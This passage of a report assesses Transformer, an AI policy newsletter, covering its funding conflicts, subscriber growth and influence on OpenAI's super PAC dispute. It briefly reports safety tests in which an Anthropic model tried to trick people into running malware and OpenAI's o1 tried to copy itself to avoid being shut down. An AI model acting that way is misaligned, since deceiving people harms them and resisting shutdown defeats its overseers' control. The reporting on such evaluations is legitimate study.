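| April briefing | Anthropic; a bill to pause AI development | None | Critical of the bill; some unflattering news about Anthropic |
| August briefing | Anthropic; three groups that share Tarbell's donors; Jasmine Sun | None | Some unflattering news about Anthropic; none of the groups or Sun |
| October lead article | An Anthropic-backed political group | None | None of Anthropic or the group |

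None of the three broke Transformer's promise, because none reported on a funder or interviewed someone who works for one. The promise covers so little that this check can't show whether Transformer keeps it.

The August briefing, for example, reported that the Foundation for American Innovation was trying to force the White House to publish its AI testing framework, quoted Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, and mentioned a researcher at Redwood Research. All three organisations have had money from Coefficient, Moskovitz or Tallinn. One standing line at the foot of each briefing would be enough to disclose these ties. These donors fund so much of the field that a note on every such item would soon become tedious.

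The briefing also recommended Sun's report on opposition to data centres in Wisconsin and Michigan. This was very probably the story that Tarbell had paid for, but Transformer did not mention the connection. Hashim may have helped choose it for funding, though it is unclear whether Sun's money came from the round he judged.

The rule does not cover the donors' investments in Anthropic either, and none of the three articles mentions those investments. Transformer does report bad news about the company. The April briefing reported that Anthropic had leaked its source code through human error, and the August briefing reported a British government test in which an Anthropic model tried to trick real people into running malware. But these are short summaries of news that was already public, which readers would expect a digest to include.

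Hashim's April essay is better evidence of independence. He attacked a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban new data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws. He called it vague and poorly thought out, even though Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund a group that campaigns for a pause. But his criticism was consistent with the donors' basic concern, because he worried that the populist movement against AI would push catastrophic risks aside.

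In the October article, Hashim was kinder to his own side. He reported that Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group, was losing ground to groups that favour AI safety, and accused it of hoping to buy AI policy with "obscene amounts of money". He disclosed that Anthropic backs Public First, one of the rival groups, which had just given another $3 million to help a congressional candidate. But he had no similarly harsh words for that spending, and described the safety groups only as "willing to outspend" their opponents.

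## Who reads Transformer, and has it changed coverage of AI policy?

Transformer had over 11,000 subscribers in April 2026, the most recent count with a firm date. Its reporting probably added to the staff pressure that led OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw $25m from a political campaign group. It is much harder to show that Transformer has changed how other outlets cover AI policy, and no evidence links it to a change in the law.

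### Subscribers and targets

Transformer and Tarbell have mostly published subscriber numbers when hiring staff or asking for money. Transformer (2025) advertised for a managing editor to help it reach its first target, 40,000 subscribers within a year. The Tarbell Center repeated that number to donors in September 2025. Transformer gave a much lower number in April 2026, in an advert for a head of audience.

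| Date | Subscribers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given | 40,000 within a year |
| September 2025 | Over 6,000 | Over 40,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 11,000 | Over 20,000 by the end of 2026 |

A year after setting its first subscriber target, Transformer had reached a little over a quarter of it, and it halved the target.

Transformer was still growing quickly, gaining about 5,000 subscribers between mid-September 2025 and early April 2026. That is about 750 a month, or roughly 9% a month, though the subscriber counts for both dates are rounded. At 9% a month it would finish 2026 with about 24,000 subscribers, and at 750 people a month, with about 17,500. Reaching 20,000 by then would take about 1,000 new subscribers a month, or growth of about 7% a month. Reaching the original target of 40,000 would have taken about 13% a month from September 2025 to the end of 2026.

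AIWI, a group that campaigns on whistleblowing at AI companies, gives a higher figure of "over 13,000 subscribers (December 2, 2025)" in a note about a Transformer article that featured its work. The date is probably that of the article, and AIWI probably looked up the count some months later. Otherwise, Transformer would have lost about 2,000 subscribers over the winter, just before telling job applicants that its audience was growing fast. A copy of Hashim's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* saved in April 2026 is consistent with this reading, because its subscription banner reads "Over 10,000 subscribers". The 13,000 may therefore be the newest figure available, but without a date it can't be used to measure growth.

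### What the count leaves out

Transformer is free, so its subscriber count includes anyone who signed up and never unsubscribed. It does not publish the share of subscribers who open its emails. Some subscribers came through advertising. By April 2026 Transformer was running paid campaigns on LinkedIn, which its new head of audience was to manage. LinkedIn is a sensible place to reach officials and policy staff, but someone who signs up after seeing an advert may well read less than someone who was on the private mailing list in 2023.

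The count also misses some readers. Since the relaunch, Transformer has published some articles only on its website. It also runs an online tracker of election spending by AI campaign groups. Its weekly briefing opens with a note to people who received it from someone else, so Transformer evidently expects subscribers to forward it.

The readers' identities matter more than either problem. According to Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter* (2025), they include senior American and British officials, leaders at every major AI company, and influential people in universities, think tanks and the media. Transformer doesn't name any of them, which is reasonable because few officials would want to appear in a job advert. But the description would be true even if Transformer reached only one executive at each company and a couple of officials in each government. In April 2026 Transformer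 added that it had grown particularly in Washington, but it didn't give a number.

### Why a small readership could matter

Few people make decisions about AI or advise those who do, so one well-placed Senate aide could matter more to Transformer than a thousand casual readers. Hashim told Filan in late 2024 that lots of people in AI, lots of journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers" read the newsletter. Journalists can pass on what they learn from it to a far larger audience. Outsiders can see almost none of this influence, because reporters seldom credit a newsletter for background or for an idea.

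Hashim also wanted to publish arguments that specialists made to one another but had not summarized in writing for anyone else. His example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought there were good reasons for them that few outsiders had seen.

Hashim gave Filan two explanations for the thin coverage of AI, one of which was money. AI reporters told him they had far more stories than time, and struggling newsrooms couldn't build AI desks as fast as the subject was changing. He admitted there was already more coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier. Filan asked why AI had so little trade press, when even pig farmers have a newsletter. Hashim guessed that technology had become so important that the general press had taken over covering it, as it has with politics.

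Hashim's other explanation was that many AI researchers thought AI able to do nearly everything a human can was possible and close, while most journalists, he said, "just don't buy it". Some journalists took the forecasts for marketing, but Hashim was sure the researchers were sincere. Filan pointed out that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI, but he doubted that any newspaper had run a big column on whether Harris or Trump would be better at preventing an AI catastrophe. Hashim thought journalists treated the fear as an interesting eccentricity, describing it without asking what would follow if it were justified.

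Filan later added a note to the transcript saying that a column of that kind had appeared a few days after the recording. Newspapers were already beginning to take up the question when Transformer was about six months old and had one regular writer. Since then, there has been far more AI news to report. In a single week's briefing in October 2026, Hashim and Irwin covered a White House task force on AI, a lawsuit by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI, and the arrest of an alleged spy at the company. Newsrooms would surely have covered all three without Transformer. It is therefore very hard to credit Transformer with the general growth in AI coverage, and any case for its influence has to rest on particular stories.

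### Citations in other outlets

Tarbell's main public evidence of Transformer's influence is a list of outlets that have cited it. In September 2025 the Tarbell Center told donors that The New York Times, Politico, Semafor, the Financial Times and The Times had cited Transformer, and that it had "positively influenced AI discourse". Transformer's two job adverts from 2025 list The New York Times, Politico, The Times, The Guardian, Axios, The Verge, Vox and TechCrunch, but not Semafor or the Financial Times. The list is the same in both adverts, so Transformer probably copied it from the first to the second.

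Neither Tarbell nor Transformer named the articles, so it is unclear whether The New York Times, for instance, credited Transformer with a scoop, quoted Hashim or linked to an analysis. A credited scoop means that other reporters learned a new fact from Transformer, while a quotation may only mean that Hashim was available to comment. The claims are plausible, since any of these outlets could easily contradict a false one, but Tarbell and Transformer were using them to attract money and staff.

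A citation can also be hostile, as when the Chinese news report on Jasmine Sun brought up Hashim's column on Jensen Huang.

Semafor is the only outlet on Tarbell's list with a visible connection to a particular Transformer story, and its article appeared a year after Tarbell made the list.

### Five stories and their results

After Transformer publishes a story, other outlets may cite it or start covering the subject themselves, and sometimes a company or a government changes what it does. For each of five stories, the table shows the furthest of these steps that the evidence supports.

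| Story | What Transformer published | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-funded adverts, July 2024 | Original reporting | None beyond publication |
| Claims about SB 1047, 2024 | Original reporting | Attention, by Hashim's account |
| OpenAI's o1 model, December 2024 | Analysis of published test results | None beyond publication |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Reported feature | None beyond publication |
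| OpenAI and Leading the Future, June 2026 | Original reporting | Probably helped to change a donor's decision |

In July 2024 Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, a group partly funded by Meta, had spent over $150,000 on Facebook adverts that played on fears of China and urged people to oppose "anti-innovation" laws. This was specific, useful information about lobbying, but it is unclear whether any other outlet or legislator used it.

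Hashim and Garrison Lovely's article about SB 1047 covered claims by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. People were already arguing about those claims on Twitter, and Hashim wanted a properly reported account of them. He told Filan that the article got "quite a lot of attention". California's governor still vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Transformer's o1 story shows the risks of quick analysis. On 5 December 2024 it ran the headline "OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down". The model had done so in a test that Apollo Research designed to find out whether such behaviour was possible. The testers gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it discover plans to replace it, and it tried to copy itself in only about 2% of runs. People who read only the headline could easily have thought the model had tried to escape in ordinary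 use. OpenAI had published the results itself, so other reporters did not need Transformer to find them. Transformer was evidently still happy with the piece four months later, when it gave it to job applicants as an example of its fast analysis.

Celia Ford's feature on SB 53 came out when Transformer relaunched, weeks before the bill became law. By then the bill's supporters and opponents had been fighting over it for months, and there is no sign that the feature affected the result.

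### Leading the Future

The clearest case concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The case is also a fair test of Tarbell's pitch to donors, because Tarbell named the group in its September 2025 appeal as an example of the industry influence that investigative journalists could expose.

Transformer's first long piece on the group, in August 2025, relied on other people's reporting, including The Wall Street Journal's news that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had joined early conversations about promoting industry-friendly policies. By the following spring, Transformer had its own sources. In its profile of Lehane, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a former OpenAI employee said colleagues had been shocked to read about the methods the crypto lobby had used under Lehane's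 guidance.

In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the company's links to Leading the Future, to which Brockman and his wife had given $25m. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, to the relief of some staff. The statement said that OpenAI had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who supported political groups did so on their own behalf.

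Later that month, Transformer published *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Its main discovery was a text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit attached to Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors. On 3 May, Leamer had told Transformer that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Leading the Future's two leaders rather than with him. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked one of those leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

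Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman's money. So Transformer found a contradiction but did not prove that OpenAI had paid. Still, the contradiction gave employees whom OpenAI had just reassured a good reason to start asking questions again.

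*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2 October 2026) described the dispute using internal Slack messages. Two weeks later, Hashim and Irwin wrote that Brockman had pulled a $25m donation because of a staff backlash "reportedly fueled, at least in part, by" Transformer's reporting. "Reportedly" presumably refers to Lovely's article, which they linked to. Lovely knows the subject well, but he is Hashim's former co-author, so he is not a wholly independent judge of how much Transformer mattered.

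Transformer doesn't deserve all the credit. OpenAI's employees were already angry in May, before the June story. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, also accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating Leading the Future. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog, exposed anonymous accounts on X run by one of Build American AI's contractors. Wired, Punchbowl and WP Intelligence had all questioned Lehane about the group.

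The June story did not cause OpenAI's change of policy on state laws either. Before it appeared, OpenAI had dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and had endorsed a much stronger one. Transformer reported both changes in the same article.

Even so, $25m is a lot for a campaign group to lose, and Transformer had evidence that no one else had published. Its reporting seems to have helped change a donor's decision. Hashim did not claim much more. In his October analysis, he attributed Leading the Future's troubles mainly to its misreading of voters, who wanted AI regulation.

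### Praise from inside the field

Some of the warmest praise for Transformer comes from people who work on AI safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads a French AI safety centre, commented on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that the newsletter was "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community", meaning roughly that people in the field depend on it to know what is going on. His comment is good evidence that specialists find Transformer useful, but weak evidence that people in Congress or the British civil service do, because his community already takes transformative AI seriously and Transformer was set up partly to reach people who don't.

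Nick Saraev, who gave Tarbell $1,000 and sometimes covers AI on YouTube, wanted the average person to understand AI safety better, but Transformer is not really written for that audience.

Zvi Mowshowitz had doubts about more investment because there is already so much technology reporting, but those doubts were about Tarbell in general, not Transformer. In the same review, which Manifund reproduces, he called Tarbell "pretty unique" and would have been fine with donors giving it a good deal more.

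His doubt weakens half of what Hashim told Filan. If AI news is plentiful, a shortage of coverage is no longer much of a reason to fund Transformer. A good digest may be worth more when there is more news to digest, but readers have plenty to choose from, including Mowshowitz's own. Transformer's original reporting is harder to replace, since more technology news would not, by itself, have turned up Leamer's text message.
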